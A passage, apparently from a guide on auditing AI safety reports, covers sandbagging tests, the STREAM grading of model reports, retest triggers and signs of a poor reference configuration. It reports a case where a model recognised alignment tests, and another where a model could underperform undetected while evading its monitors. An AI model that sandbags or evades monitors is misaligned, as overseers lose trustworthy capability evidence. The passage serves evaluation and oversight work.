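The validity checks should include evidence that complicates the result. For example, OpenAI describes tests of GPT-5.5 by Apollo Research in which the model had reason to think that a high score might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so there was little sign of deliberate underperformance. But Apollo also reported that 52% of these samples contained moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition, so a reader who saw only the scores would be too confident in them.

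Some details, such as a working method for bypassing a filter, could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving these out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party, and publishing a statement from that party.

### Checking published reports

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used STREAM to grade the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in their summary. But none included an example question or full details of elicitation, or specified a concrete result that would have proved its conclusions wrong.

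Reporting also varied within a single document. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the grades describe common practice at the time rather than a failure to follow a standard. The three graders helped write STREAM, though they sent their grades to the companies for comment.

One of their examples shows how a missing detail can hide a difference between models. OpenAI's o3 and its older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that required them to pick one correct answer. When the test's designer, SecureBio, later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The o3 report mentioned the single-answer format, but readers would also need to know that this format made the test easier and might have hidden o3's improvement.

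A more recent example is the safety overview that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra. It states its main claims clearly, including that Astra reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but gives very few numbers. It describes Astra as "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks without giving a success rate, and it omits token budgets, reasoning settings and confidence intervals. For the replay of Codex tasks described earlier, it reports only that Astra received roughly half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, which isn't enough to estimate the number of incidents.

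These gaps are in a short summary that refers readers to the full system card. The card gives more detail in places. For example, it reports workplace test results with and without the confirmation policy. But it doesn't define what counted as an attack in AISI's early simulation, a detail both standards would require.

The overview warns that Astra could deliberately underperform in a test without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. If Astra gets a low score on a dangerous task, a report should therefore offer more evidence of inability than the fact that nothing suspicious was found in its reasoning.

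### When to test again

If only the shares of use change, the shop can update its average without new tests. If the configuration itself changes, the old rate may no longer apply, and the shop needs to run new tests.

| Change | Why the old figure may be wrong | First response |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | It may be dangerous in combination with existing permissions | Test it with the widest permissions the agent will have |
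| New scaffold | Different memory, retries or instructions can change both ability and behaviour | Run the same tasks in the old and new scaffolds |
| Larger budget | Longer runs and extra attempts create more chances of harm | Extend the tests to the new limit |
| Wider permissions | The same mistake may do more damage | Estimate the severity again, then test whether the rate has changed |
| Changed usage | The shares of use are out of date, and the tasks may be harder | Recalculate the average, and retest if the tasks have changed |

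Wider permissions can make an agent's errors more costly even if it behaves exactly as before. Suppose the page writer gains permission to publish its drafts, and the average cost of an error rises from $2 to $500. The same 490 errors would then cost $245,000 instead of $980, and the page writer would go from the least costly configuration to the second most costly.

A product can also need new tests even when the shop has changed nothing. The model's provider may release an update, someone may publish a new jailbreak, or lower prices may let an attacker afford more attempts.

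The shop should set its triggers in advance, for example by requiring a review whenever a configuration's share doubles or the expected total cost rises by a quarter, and it needs monitoring that can detect these changes. NIST (2026) reviewed the monitoring of deployed AI systems through three workshops and a literature review, and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring, so the shop will probably have to design some of its monitoring itself.

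A quick retest can reveal large problems, but by the 3/n rule, 50 harmless runs couldn't show that a configuration stays below the shop's 1% limit.

### Signs of a badly chosen reference configuration

A reader can often spot a poor choice without repeating any tests. These signs are worth looking for:

- The report gives a score for the model but doesn't identify the scaffold, tools or budget.
- The product has tools or permissions that the tested setup lacked.
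- The evidence that a model can't do something comes from runs in which it refused to try.
- The developer describes a score as the model's limit, though it was still rising at the largest budget.
- The average covers nearly all use, but there is no information about the rest.
- The developer tested only the public product, though its staff or partners use the model with fewer safeguards.
- The sensitivity analysis varied only minor settings, such as the wording of a prompt, and left permissions and tools the same.
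- The new model's result comes from a different setup from the old model's, and nobody ran both models in the same one.
- The developer chose the threshold after seeing the score.

Some differences between the tested and deployed configurations have innocent explanations. A developer may have changed the scaffold because the old one no longer worked, or left out a permission because testing it safely was impossible. The reader should then look for a narrower claim that matches the test. If the developer tested an agent without internet access, for example, the result may support a claim about use on a closed network, but the report shouldn't apply it to a product that can browse the web.
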